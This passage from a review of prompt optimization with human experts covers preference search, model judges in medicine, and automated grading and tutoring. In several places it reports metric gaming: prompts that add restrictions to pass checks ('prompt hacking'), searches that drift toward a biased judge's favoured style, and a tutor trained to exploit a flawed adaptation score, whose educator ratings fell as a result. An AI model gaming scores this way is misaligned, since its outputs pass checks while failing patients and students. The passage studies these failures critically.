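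The design could make the model behave more as intended where F1 is a poor measure of that behavior. It could also make prompts more legible, because users can refuse one they don't understand. Li and Klinger measured neither benefit. They tested the system by having a program pick the prompt with the higher F1 over 15 rounds on three sets of texts labelled by emotion. Scores tended to rise, which shows that the underlying search can work, but no person took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether human choice adds anything.

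A choice between two prompts also carries little information. A doctor who dislikes both can't say why, and the version Li and Klinger describe doesn't let users edit prompts. The few cases shown may be unrepresentative, and a model's explanation can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### How Promptimizer works

Promptimizer lets people say more. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, designed it for social media users who want to filter comments, for example to catch hate speech or find questions worth answering. Each prompt has a general description, a list of things to catch, a list of things not to catch and four solved examples. The process has five steps:

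1. **Vote.** The model classifies comments in batches of five. It goes through each batch five times, in a different order each time, and the majority decides.
2. **Ask for labels.** The user labels comments on which the five votes disagreed. If there are too few of these, the program adds comments that the model decided to catch.
3. **Group the errors.** A language model explains each mistake, and the program groups explanations with similar meanings. It summarizes each group for the user as a failure pattern.
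4. **Propose edits.** For each group, the language model may add a rule about what to catch, add a rule about what not to catch, or edit an existing rule of either type.
5. **Let the user pick.** The program scores the edited prompts on the labelled comments and shows the best ones. The user chooses one.

The user can also start from a single mistake that seems important. The language model suggests why it happened, and the user corrects that explanation before the program proposes edits. This lets the user directly add knowledge that a label leaves out.

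The voting makes the results more stable. Suppose the model would catch a certain comment 70% of the time. Two single runs would agree on it only 58% of the time. A majority of five votes would catch it about 84% of the time, and two such majorities would agree 73% of the time. These figures assume the votes are independent, which may not be quite true.

The voting also directs the user's effort. If the model catches a comment with probability $q$ on each run, the chance that five votes are not unanimous is

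$$1 - q^5 - (1-q)^5$$

This is 94% when $q$ is 0.5 but only 5% when $q$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The user therefore spends little time labelling comments on which the model is consistent.

In medicine, however, consistent errors may be the most dangerous. If a model almost never recognizes an unusual description of a heart attack, its votes will nearly always agree, and the program will rarely send such a case to a doctor. The fallback in the second step doesn't help, because it adds only cases the model caught. A medical version should also show doctors a random sample of the cases the model passed over.

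A program that fixes mistakes one at a time may add a narrow rule for each. Grouping similar mistakes lets one general rule cover them all and gives the user a manageable set to review. But the language model writes the explanations that the program groups, so a wrong explanation can put an error in the wrong group.

Promptimizer could improve all four parts of control. The user's guidance could help with intended behavior, the votes with stability, and the short rules with legibility. Puffin, a tool for YouTube creators that uses the method, also estimates how many mistakes each edit would fix or introduce, which could help with side effects. In an experiment with 16 people, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen comments was about the same as with ProTeGi. They also asked participants how easy the changes were to understand. They did not test whether participants could predict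 an edit's effects, and they did not report how many correct answers on unseen comments each edit made wrong.

### An example with chest pain

A hypothetical hospital uses the same process to find notes about patients with chest pain. Its prompt has one rule about what to flag: "The note mentions chest pain, pressure or tightness." A doctor has labelled 40 notes, and the prompt gets 34 of them right. Three of the six errors are false alarms on these notes:

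| Note | Votes to flag | Model's explanation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Father had chest pain before his heart attack." | 4 of 5 | The father had the pain |
| "Routine check-up. Brother recently treated for chest pain." | 3 of 5 | The note describes the brother's pain |
| "Tired and breathless. Mother's chest pain began this way." | 3 of 5 | The chest pain was the mother's |

The explanations are alike, so the program puts the errors in one group and describes the pattern as "chest pain that belongs to a relative". The language model then proposes two edits:

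| Edit | Type | Fixed | Broken | Right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Do not flag chest pain mentioned in connection with a relative." | New rule about what not to flag | 3 | 1 | 36 |
| B: "The note says that the patient has chest pain, pressure or tightness." | Change to the existing rule | 2 | 0 | 36 |

Edit A introduces an error on a note that reads "Wife says he woke with chest pain." Edit B leaves one false alarm, on the note about the mother. Both prompts now produce correct answers for 36 notes, so a search based on accuracy alone would rank them equally.

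The doctor chooses B, partly because missing a case of chest pain is worse than a false alarm. A search could have taken that into account with a weighted score. The doctor also expects edit A to miss many notes in which relatives describe the symptoms because the patient is confused, very ill or too young to explain. This second reason is harder to put in a score. The doctor knows that such notes are common in emergency care, but only one of the 40 labelled notes was like this.

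That expectation is about medicine, and it could still be wrong about the model. The doctor should collect more notes in which relatives speak for patients and run both prompts on them. If edit B misses just as many as the other prompt, the doctor was right about the patients but wrong about how the wording would affect the model.

### After the search

Finally, experts can contribute after the program has finished. *Promptomatix* (Murthy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets users select a passage of the finished prompt and comment on it. The system records where the passage begins and ends so that the next revision can address the comment in the right place. A clinician could mark a definition as out of date without writing a replacement. This could improve legibility and make it easier to request a specific change. The paper's main results cover output quality and prompt length. They do not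 show whether a comment changes only the behavior it was meant to change.

Experts can also edit the final prompt themselves, but the old test score doesn't apply to the edited version. If the expert made the edit after reading the test errors, the team needs a second set of unseen cases to test it.

A hospital might instead ask a clinician only to approve or reject the result. The clinician would need more than a single accuracy figure to decide well. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, one new prompt for a privacy task fixed 10 of 38 answers and broke none, so it would be easy to approve. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay questions, the new prompt fixed 7 answers and broke 6, and a reviewer would want to read those 6 before deciding.

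Their method keeps every version of the prompt along with the answers it changed, which also makes edits easier to reverse. From the second round on, it shows the language model which answers its last edit fixed and which it broke. In an exploratory test on the hearsay questions, this reduced churn by about 40% on the examples used for learning but did not improve accuracy on unseen ones. A hospital that values stability would still benefit from less churn at the same accuracy.

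People can keep guiding the search after a prompt is in use. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes a system for processing public comments in which people check a small share of the outputs. The system traces their feedback to the prompt that produced each output and uses it to help choose the next prompts. A second prompt has a language model criticize the outputs, and the system adjusts that prompt so that the criticism agrees with the human feedback.

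This could help keep behavior stable as new kinds of cases arrive. But it also means the prompt in use can change without anyone's approval, which would be hard to accept in a hospital.

The delivery company's process is more cautious. Human reviewers still check every appeal, so their decisions provide new labels at no extra cost. After about five similar errors, the system starts a new round of refinement. It usually changes one or two rules and tests the changes on past cases. A hospital where doctors don't recheck every note would have to pay for those labels or accept that the search will miss some errors.

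## Using preferences as the score

Labels can guide a search only when each case has a right answer. A letter explaining a diagnosis to a patient and a comment on a student's essay don't have one. Doctors and teachers often find it hard to rate such texts consistently from 1 to 10, but most can say which of two versions is better, and a search can use those choices as its score.

People disagree about whether experts or a language model should choose between outputs. If a model can compare outputs as well as an expert, the expert only has to write down the criteria, and the search can run without further expert input. Otherwise, experts have to keep comparing outputs to supply the score while the search runs.

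### Learning hidden scores from choices

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, designed a search that learns only from a user's choices. They assume that every prompt $p$ has a hidden score $u(p)$, which users can't state but which affects what they choose. The chance that a user prefers the output of prompt $p_1$ to that of $p_2$ is

$$\Pr(p_1 \succ p_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(p_1) - u(p_2))}}$$

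This is the Bradley-Terry formula, and closely related formulas rank chess players from their results. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. Two prompts with equal scores each win half the time, while a prompt that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

The search works like this:

1. **Generate candidates.** The user supplies a rough prompt or a few solved examples, and a language model writes about 200 candidate prompts.
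2. **Estimate the scores.** A small neural network predicts each prompt's hidden score from a list of numbers that represents its text. After every choice, the program retrains the network so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices the user has actually made.
3. **Pick a pair.** The first prompt is the one with the highest predicted score, and a separate rule picks its rival.
4. **Ask the user.** The model produces an output with each prompt, and the user picks the better one.
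5. **Return a prompt.** At the end, the program returns the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has shown.

The network reduces the number of choices the user has to make. If each choice eliminated only one prompt, finding the best of 200 would take 199 choices. Because the network predicts similar scores for similar prompts, each choice also provides evidence about prompts the user hasn't seen.

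The rule for the rival balances promise against uncertainty, as ProTeGi's testing rule does. It picks the prompt with the highest value of

$$\hat{u}(p) + \nu \, d(p, p_1)$$

where $\hat{u}(p)$ is the predicted score and $\nu$ is a constant. The term $d(p, p_1)$ is large when $p$ differs from the first prompt in ways that earlier comparisons haven't covered.

Suppose a teacher is choosing a prompt for writing comments on essays, and $\nu$ is 1:

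| Prompt | Predicted score | Uncertainty relative to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The program picks A and pairs it with C. B looks more promising than C, but the teacher has already compared prompts like B, so there is less to learn from it. The formula gives A a 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%, chance of being preferred to C.

The teacher's choice changes the estimates more when it is unexpected. In a simplified version that adjusts the two scores directly with a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.5 × 0.69 if the teacher picks C. A falls to 0.86 and C rises to 0.74, so the next prediction gives A only a 53% chance. If the teacher had picked A, each score would have moved by 0.5 × 0.31, and A's chance would have risen to 75%.

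Lin and colleagues simulated all the choices in their experiments rather than collecting them from people. For 30 short text tasks, they measured each prompt's accuracy on 20 labelled examples and used the formula to simulate a user who tends to prefer the more accurate prompt. They also simulated preferences between images and between chatbot replies. Their method beat random search and two other methods that learn from preferences. On one task, naming the larger of two animals, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 30% at the start to 55% after 60 choices and 100% after 120.

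The simulated user also chose more consistently than most teachers do. Lin and colleagues rescaled the hidden scores to a standard deviation of 10 to limit the noise, so a prompt one standard deviation better than its rival would win more than 99.99% of the time. When they made the choices very noisy, all the methods performed similarly.

### Letting a model choose

Making 120 choices is a lot to ask of a doctor. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person with a model judge. In each comparison, or duel, the judge chooses between two prompts on the same input. The method, PDO, needs no labels.

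PDO keeps a table of how often each prompt has beaten each other prompt, and ranks prompts by how many others they beat more than half the time. This allows for preferences that form a cycle, which the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent. For example, a judge might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is kinder. If each prompt gets a single score, no set of scores fits all three preferences.

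To choose the next duel, PDO draws a random win rate for each pair from the range that is plausible given the results so far. If A has won 3 of 4 duels against B, and every win rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 19% chance that B is the better prompt. After 30 wins in 40 duels, that chance is below 0.1%. PDO therefore runs most of its duels between strong prompts whose order is still uncertain. Twice during the search, it drops the ten weakest prompts and replaces them with variants of the best three.

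Among methods that used no labels, PDO scored highest on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks with Llama-3.3-70B. On a set of puzzles about who is lying, its prompts scored 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best method. But on two tasks, its prompts did worse than giving the model no extra instruction.

The results depended on the judge. Wu and colleagues measured how often it picked the right answer when two prompts gave different ones, where guessing would score 50%:

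| Task | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 59% | 87% |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 89% | 98% |
| Puzzles about who is lying | 85% | 99% |

On the shapes task, the prompt that PDO chose with Llama as judge scored 59.8%. The prompt chosen from the same candidates by accuracy on labelled examples scored 71.2%, so using the weak judge lowered the score by about 11 points. With a stronger judge, PDO found better prompts in the same number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that a team could pay for a strong judge during the search and then run the prompt on a cheaper model.

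In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), the judge also explains its choices. It reads the outputs of two prompts, but not the prompts themselves, then picks the better set according to criteria written in plain language and writes feedback. A second model uses the feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, using GPT-5 as the judge. When the judge could see the correct answers, PrefPO averaged 87.5%, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%). When it couldn't, PrefPO averaged 83.9%, compared with 82.9% for a fixed prompt with three solved examples. The runs where the judge couldn't see the answers still seem to have used labelled examples to choose the final prompt, so a search with no labels might do worse.

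Despite the average, the judge failed on one task, working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Without the answers, it picked the better prompt between 42% and 54% of the time, which is about chance, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With answers to 50 examples, the judge was right 90% of the time and the average rewrite raised accuracy by 11 points. When the criteria were easy to check, such as a word limit or a list of required words, the judge was right 82% of the time even without answers.

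### Meeting the criteria without serving their purpose

Even an accurate judge can give higher scores to prompts that add restrictions beyond the criteria just to make a pass more likely. Singhal and colleagues call this "prompt hacking." When an instruction asked for at least 50 sentences, one rewritten prompt required exactly 65. Others cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the task allowed. The outputs pass more often, but the model has less freedom to write a good answer.

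They looked for this in 148 writing instructions that GPT-4o didn't follow reliably. A language model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original instructions, before any search had changed them, and no person checked its verdicts. The difference between the methods is therefore more trustworthy than either rate. Asking PrefPO to make only minimal changes lowered its rate to 31%, but also lowered the share of prompts that passed all 20 test runs from 82.4% to 75.7%.

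A school's criterion might be that every comment on an essay must name a strength. A search could satisfy it by adding "Begin by praising the student's effort" to the prompt. Every comment would then pass without telling the student what was good about the essay. The teacher who wrote the criterion would probably notice the problem after reading five or six comments, but a model judge that applies the criterion as written would keep passing them.

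### What written feedback adds

A choice between two outputs doesn't record how much is at stake. Suppose prompt A gives slightly clearer medication advice than prompt B in 19 of 20 cases, but tells the patient to take a double dose in the other. A doctor comparing outputs case by case will choose A 19 times, and PDO would rank A above B because A wins more than half its duels. The doctor needs a way to say that the double-dose error rules A out.

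*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) lets the user say such things. It tunes numerical settings rather than prompts, so it applies only indirectly here. In each round, a language model asks the user questions about the latest results, and the user answers in ordinary words. The language model uses all the answers so far to label pairs of results as better or worse. A statistical model fitted to these labels estimates how good each setting is and how uncertain that estimate is, then proposes the next settings to try.

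One message can settle many comparisons. Ten results form 45 pairs, and a statement such as "safety matters most, and weight only matters once the car is safe" may decide most of them. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared LILO with methods that learn from choices or numerical ratings, on problems such as car design and indoor climate. With one written message per round, LILO did as well as the other methods did with 8 to 16 choices or ratings, and sometimes better. LILO's advantage was largest in the first few rounds and shrank as the other methods collected more data.

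A language model also played the user in these experiments, working from an exact written description of the preferences it was to express. A real doctor rarely has such a description. In the main tests, Llama-3.3-70B both simulated the user and interpreted the user's messages, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting text from a copy of itself. A doctor's comment could be vaguer, or could contradict one from the week before.

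The experiments support keeping the language model's role narrow. When it proposed new settings directly from the user's comments, its proposals often started well but then stopped improving. Its guidance was also more reliable when it compared two results than when it rated each one separately. Wu and colleagues found the same for prompts in seven of eight tests.

### When the judge's errors become the target

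Advocates of search alone can point out that a model judge costs little and applies the same criteria to every output. It is often more consistent than people. When Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate how readable and easy to maintain some prompts were, the raters hardly agreed (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's repeated ratings of the prompts were far more consistent, at 0.90 on a similar scale.

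A consistent judge can still be wrong, and random errors affect a search very differently from systematic ones. Suppose two prompts give different answers on some cases, and prompt A is right in 70% of those. With a judge that picks the right answer 89% of the time, A wins 0.7 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 66% of the duels. With a judge that is right 59% of the time, A wins about 54%. A still comes out ahead, but it takes roughly 19 times as many duels to establish that with the same confidence.

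Suppose prompt B produces longer answers and the judge tends to favor length. The judge picks B in 60% of the cases where A is right, and in 90% of the cases where B is right. B then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 69% of the duels, although A is right more than twice as often. Running more duels only makes the program more likely to select B, the worse prompt. If the program then generates variants of B, their answers may be even longer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may favor the judge's preferred style over real quality.

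As a check on the original judge, four other models rescored a sample of outputs, and all four rated PDO's prompts above those of a rival method, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Ten people then compared 20 pairs of outputs and agreed with the original judge 87% of the time on average. These results are reassuring for everyday search questions, though 20 pairs is a small sample and models from different companies may share the same biases. The checks provide little evidence about medical advice, where the raters would need to be clinicians.

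### How often model judges agree with experts

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used model judges in medicine. Where researchers compared the judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks.

Agreement is highest on narrow questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with trained annotators on 3,864 specific checklist items, and they agreed on 95.4%. That figure includes agreement by chance. If both had passed 90% of the items, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.74, which is still good.

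Agreement is lower on broader judgments. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a model's scores for clinical intake notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one set of cases, depending on the rubric. Correlation can't reveal that a judge is always too generous, because adding a point to every score doesn't change the correlation. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites earlier work in which experts and GPT-4o agreed on the correctness of 75% of clinical answers, and another study that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health.

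The most worrying results involve safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and two independent clinicians assessed 50 answers to questions that left out important facts. GPT-5.5 agreed poorly with the stricter clinician (kappa 0.26) and accepted 17 answers that the clinician rejected. Grok was the best judge, with a kappa of 0.55, and accepting an answer only when all four models approved it raised this only to 0.56. With 50 answers, these figures are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.04 to 0.45.

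Errors of this kind are especially bad for a search. An overly strict judge may slow the search by rejecting good prompts, but an overly lenient one accepts prompts that make the model sound confident when it should have asked for more information, and a search that tries hundreds of prompts is likely to find some. Using the same model to produce and judge outputs could make this worse, since *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that judges may favor their own outputs.

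Experts disagree with one another, so a model can't be expected to agree with them perfectly, but the differences between models and physicians are more than random noise. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

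That advice suggests dividing the work between models and clinicians. A model can probably check whether a discharge letter lists every drug and dose. Clinicians should supply the preferences on whether the letter's advice is safe for the patient, at least until a model has matched them on safety. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) treats even completeness as an open question when there is no fixed list of what an answer should contain.

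The search will favor the kinds of output that the judge overrates, so a check before the search isn't enough. Clinicians who didn't guide the search should also compare the selected prompt with the starting one in a blind test on unseen cases. With 100 cases, the selected prompt would need at least 61 wins for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The clinicians should write down any output they consider dangerous, since a prompt that wins 61 cases could still recommend a double dose in one of the other 39.

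## Does expert input improve automated grading and teaching?

Grading offers a fairly direct test of expert input because two methods from overlapping research teams at Michigan State University differ mainly in whether an expert takes part. GradeOpt searches for better grading instructions automatically, while GradeHITL runs a similar search but also asks a grading expert questions. Both use GPT-4o to grade short written answers that human experts have already graded, and the search learns from those grades.

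### How GradeOpt rewrites grading guidelines

Chu, Shomer and colleagues (2024), in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, start from guidelines written for human graders. These contain the question, the key concept it tests and a scoring rubric. The program never edits those parts. It adds a list of "adaptation rules" and searches for rules that bring the model's grades closer to the experts' grades, using a reflection loop:

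1. **Grade.** The model grades a batch of 64 answers and explains its reasoning.
2. **Reflect.** It reads up to eight of the answers it graded wrongly, works out what went wrong and suggests new rules.
3. **Refine.** It adds, edits or deletes adaptation rules.
4. **Select.** The program keeps the four versions with the highest kappa on a validation set.

On eight questions about teaching mathematics, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 67% with the original guidelines, 80% after a search with ProTeGi and 83% with GradeOpt. Search alone therefore improved accuracy considerably before any expert took part.

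Much of that benefit disappeared when Chu and colleagues tried two of the questions on a new group of teachers. On one, accuracy fell from 92% to 70%, which was only three points better than with the original guidelines. A further search with 100 newly labelled answers raised accuracy to 78%. On the other question, GradeOpt's advantage over the original guidelines shrank from 19 points to 7.

The gain also depends on the model. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GradeOpt on three sets of answers. With GPT-5 mini, GradeOpt raised accuracy on one set from 73.4% to 82.9%, while GEPA reached 75.6%. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, GradeOpt did slightly worse than the plain prompt on two of the three sets.

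Even when the rubric's text is locked, added rules can change how it is applied. One question shows a student's work on shadows and asks what the student probably understands about the relationship between an object's height and its shadow. The rubric awards two points for a clear and explicit analysis of the proportional relationship. One teacher answered that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The expert gave this answer two points, but the model gave it one. GradeOpt then added a rule that such an answer should get two points "even if it lacks specific evidence from the student's work."

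The rubric's wording is unchanged, but the model now requires less for full marks. This rule matches the expert's grade for that answer, but the expert might not accept it for every similar answer. One way to find out is to ask the expert.

### How GradeHITL uses an expert

Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, added that step. The rubric stays locked and only the adaptation rules change, but the rules can now draw on an expert's answers:

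1. **Ask.** The model reads the rubric with some graded answers and writes questions about anything unclear, such as what a term means or how fully an answer must express an idea.
2. **Answer.** The program ranks the questions by how unsure the model was about the grades behind them. An expert answers the top ones, and a language model answers the rest.
3. **Check.** The program discards answers that lead to wrong grades on validation examples.
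4. **Choose.** A trained selector picks two question-and-answer pairs to show the model when it reflects on its errors. In training, the selector gains a point when the revised rules correct a wrong grade and loses a point when they don't.

This design could capture knowledge that labels leave out, such as whether an answer graded 1 was too vague or missed the concept.

Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL on 1,376 answers that teachers gave to six questions. They used 80% of the answers for the search and 20% for testing, and averaged three runs. They also tried a version that picked question-and-answer pairs at random. The table shows accuracy in percent:

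| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75 | 51 | 60 | 70 | 51 | 66 | 62.2 |
| GradeOpt | 86 | 70 | 75 | 84 | 73 | 89 | 79.5 |
| GradeHITL, random pairs | 87 | 72 | 75 | 82 | 72 | 89 | 79.5 |
| GradeHITL, trained selector | 89 | 72 | 77 | 86 | 77 | 91 | 82.0 |

### How much did the expert add?

GradeHITL beat GradeOpt on all six questions, by two to four points. If the two methods were equally good, GradeHITL would win all six only about 1.6% of the time. But the gain is small compared with the 17 points that GradeOpt had already added to the plain prompt. Each question had about 46 test answers, so one answer changes the score by about two points. In total, GradeHITL graded roughly 7 more of the 275 answers correctly than GradeOpt did.

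The more grades changed, the more easily chance could explain a net gain of seven. If GradeHITL corrected 7 grades and introduced no new errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it corrected 20 and introduced 13 new errors, a difference that large would be quite common even between equally good methods. The published averages don't distinguish these cases.

The comparison may not be fair either. Five of the six accuracies given for GradeOpt are identical to those in the earlier GradeOpt paper, so Li and colleagues may have reused the old results. If so, the two methods may have been tested on different answers.

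Even if the gain is real, it might not come from the expert. Average accuracy with random pairs was the same as GradeOpt's. Average kappa was slightly higher (0.63 against 0.60), and quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was slightly lower (0.72 against 0.74). Having an expert's answers available was therefore not enough to produce the gain.

The selector accounted for the difference, and it had learned from labelled answers to the other five questions, which GradeOpt didn't have. Li and colleagues also didn't test a version of GradeHITL in which a language model answers every question, although writing out questions and answers might help the model even without an expert. With only one expert, they couldn't tell whether another expert's answers would have worked as well.

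A better search might provide a similar gain without an expert. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, argue that GradeOpt produces vague rules because it mixes different kinds of error in one round, a problem they call "rule dilution." Their program, CARO, handles each kind of error separately. For example, it groups together answers that deserve 0 but receive 1. It also warns the model about side effects, since a stricter rule for earning 1 can push answers that deserve 1 down to 0. They report that CARO, which uses no expert answers during its search, outperforms existing search methods. A new test of GradeHITL should compare it with a search of this quality.

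### What would show control over grades

Li and colleagues write that the exchange between people and the model ensures "highly controllable grading standards." Their experiment measures only agreement with existing grades, which is the first part of control. It doesn't show what happens when a teacher wants to change the standard.

*RubricWorld* offers a useful way to measure this by comparing the grades of the same answers before and after an edit. Each decision it counts is whether an answer belongs above or below a boundary between two scores, such as 3 and 4. The correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that become right. The degradation rate is the share of right decisions that become wrong, which is the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it. If an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and breaks 2 of 80 right ones, the correction rate is 30% and the degradation rate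 is 2.5%.

The effect of an edit can depend on what is already in the rubric. In an illustration by Pu and colleagues, the same edit corrects 41 grades and introduces 10 errors when it follows one earlier change, but corrects 7 and introduces 23 when it follows a different one. They don't claim to know how common such reversals are, but the example is a good reason to retest an edit after other parts of the rubric change.

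Their program accepts an edit only if it passes limits on both rates. On student essays, the final rubric turned 3.2% of correct decisions into errors, compared with 7.8% under a looser rule, and agreement with human graders was only slightly lower. The stated limit requires an edit to correct at least 80% of the errors it targets, but the selected edits corrected 16.2% on average. Few of them should have passed, so it's unclear how the limit worked in practice.

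These rates hold only if the correct grades stay the same. When a teacher changes a criterion, some of the correct grades change, so someone has to regrade a sample under the new standard.

Suppose a teacher decides that answers to the shadow question must now cite evidence from the student's work to earn two points. The teacher changes the rubric and regrades 200 unseen answers. Forty should drop from two points to one, and the other 160 should keep their grades. GradeOpt's added rule still tells the model to award two points without such evidence, which contradicts the new criterion. The results might look like this:

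| | Grades changed among the 40 that should drop | Grades changed among the 160 that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, run again | 1 | 5 |
| New criterion, old added rule kept | 12 | 9 |
| New criterion, old added rule removed | 36 | 11 |

The first row shows how much grades vary in a rerun without any edit. In the second, the teacher has changed the official rubric, but most of the affected grades stay the same. In the third, 36 of the 40 affected grades change, and only about six more of the other grades change than in the rerun. This third result would be good evidence of control. The same test could be run on handwritten prompts, search alone and hybrid methods.

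In a study of *iRULER* (2026), a tool for writing and refining scoring rubrics, one participant noticed that the criterion for organization also seemed to cover grammar and wanted to limit it to structure. A test of that change should look at each criterion separately, because an essay's total score can match the experts' total even when the scores on individual criteria don't match. The tool's total scores agreed well with those of human experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, but agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use.

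Knowing which criterion produced each mark would also help a teacher see whether the model had applied the old added rule. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) requires a useful grading assistant to provide this information and leaves the final grade to the instructor.

### Tuning an AI tutor's prompt

Teaching is harder to score than grading, because a good reply to a confused student can take many forms. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes a program that tuned tutoring prompts against a rubric of eight qualities. A language model judged simulated conversations with a frustrated learner, another suggested edits to improve the weakest qualities, and the program kept an edit if the score rose.

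The search started from two prompts. One was a detailed ordinary teaching prompt. The other drew on the philosopher Hegel's idea of recognition and told the tutor to treat the learner as an independent person. The table gives scores out of 100:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary, tuned | Recognition prompt | Recognition, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 72.9 |
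| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35.7 | 45.0 | 47.9 | 71.2 |

Search added much more to the recognition prompt than to the ordinary one. This fits the case for hybrid methods, in which a person's idea about teaching gives the program something better to build on. But one of the eight qualities in the rubric is "recognition quality", so the judge rewarded part of what the prompt asked for. The table also covers only one teaching scenario, and most of its figures come from just four or five runs. The AI agent Claude Code wrote the paper under Magee's direction.

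In a second experiment, a person stepped in during the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 already scored 90 on the two qualities the program was trying to improve. Three automated attempts added strict rules and lowered the score to between 73 and 85. The person running the search then told the program to be dramatic and "try different roles," and the next version scored 95. Each version had only one run, so a five-point gain could easily be luck. The guidance also came from someone running the experiment rather than a teacher working with students.

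By contrast, about 300 lines of detailed rules raised Qwen's score from 35 to 75. Haiku's score fell from 90 to 62 with the prompt tuned for Qwen.

### When a better teaching score means worse teaching

A model judge produced all the tutoring scores above, and a recent experiment shows that an automated teaching score can be badly misleading. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a score for how well a tutor adapts to a student. The tutor plans five activities and makes five choices for each, such as how much support to give. Fixed tables based on theories of learning rate each choice for that student's situation.

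If $f(c_a)$ is the average rating of the choices $c_a$ made for activity $a$, the score for the whole plan is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5} f(c_a)$$

The student's situation stays the same in all five terms, so the best choices for the first activity are also best for the other four. A tutor can get the highest possible score by making those choices all five times. A real student should learn something from the first activity and need something different from the next.

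The researchers trained an open model to improve on the lowest-scoring cases, and it learned to repeat itself in this way. The average score on those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans came from the corrected tutor, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

This experiment changed the model's internal numbers rather than its prompt. A prompt search that used the same score would also reward exploiting its fault, and one instruction to reuse the best activity could be enough to do so. The educators helped by noticing this fault rather than by suggesting better wording. Pausing the search for blind ratings like theirs might reveal the problem before students noticed it.

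### Results with real students

PromptHive is a tool that lets subject experts write prompts together, without automated search. Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked ten people who had written math hints by hand to use it to write prompts for generating hints for a college algebra textbook. Participants tested their prompts on randomly chosen problems, compared versions and borrowed from one another. For 51 of 59 lessons, they adapted a general prompt instead of using it unchanged.

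The work was much easier than writing hints by hand. Average workload ratings fell from 55 to 27 out of 100, and a job that had taken months took hours. Many participants felt they could steer the model, although one found it "stubborn" when a prompt had to cover the whole textbook.

Reza and colleagues then measured what students learned. The analysis covered 225 undergraduates, who took a short test, practiced with either PromptHive's hints or the older handwritten ones, and took the same test again. Scores rose by 8.13 points with PromptHive and 7.47 points with handwritten hints, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.688). Results varied widely by lesson, with PromptHive's hints ahead by 11 points in one and behind by 11 in another.

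The result suggests that hints from expert-written prompts can be about as useful as handwritten ones, though it doesn't prove they are equally useful. No group received hints from a plain prompt or an automated search, so it's unclear what the experts' prompts contributed. There was also no group that practiced without hints, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the hints rather than from seeing the same questions twice.

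A more recent study, *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), combined experts' prompts with automated selection. A program chose among 20 tutoring prompts according to the school subject. A language model had written the prompts as variations on experts' templates, and education experts had checked them. In simulated conversations, the selected prompts scored 0.694 on a set of teaching criteria, compared with 0.647 for the single expert-refined prompt a tutoring company was already using.

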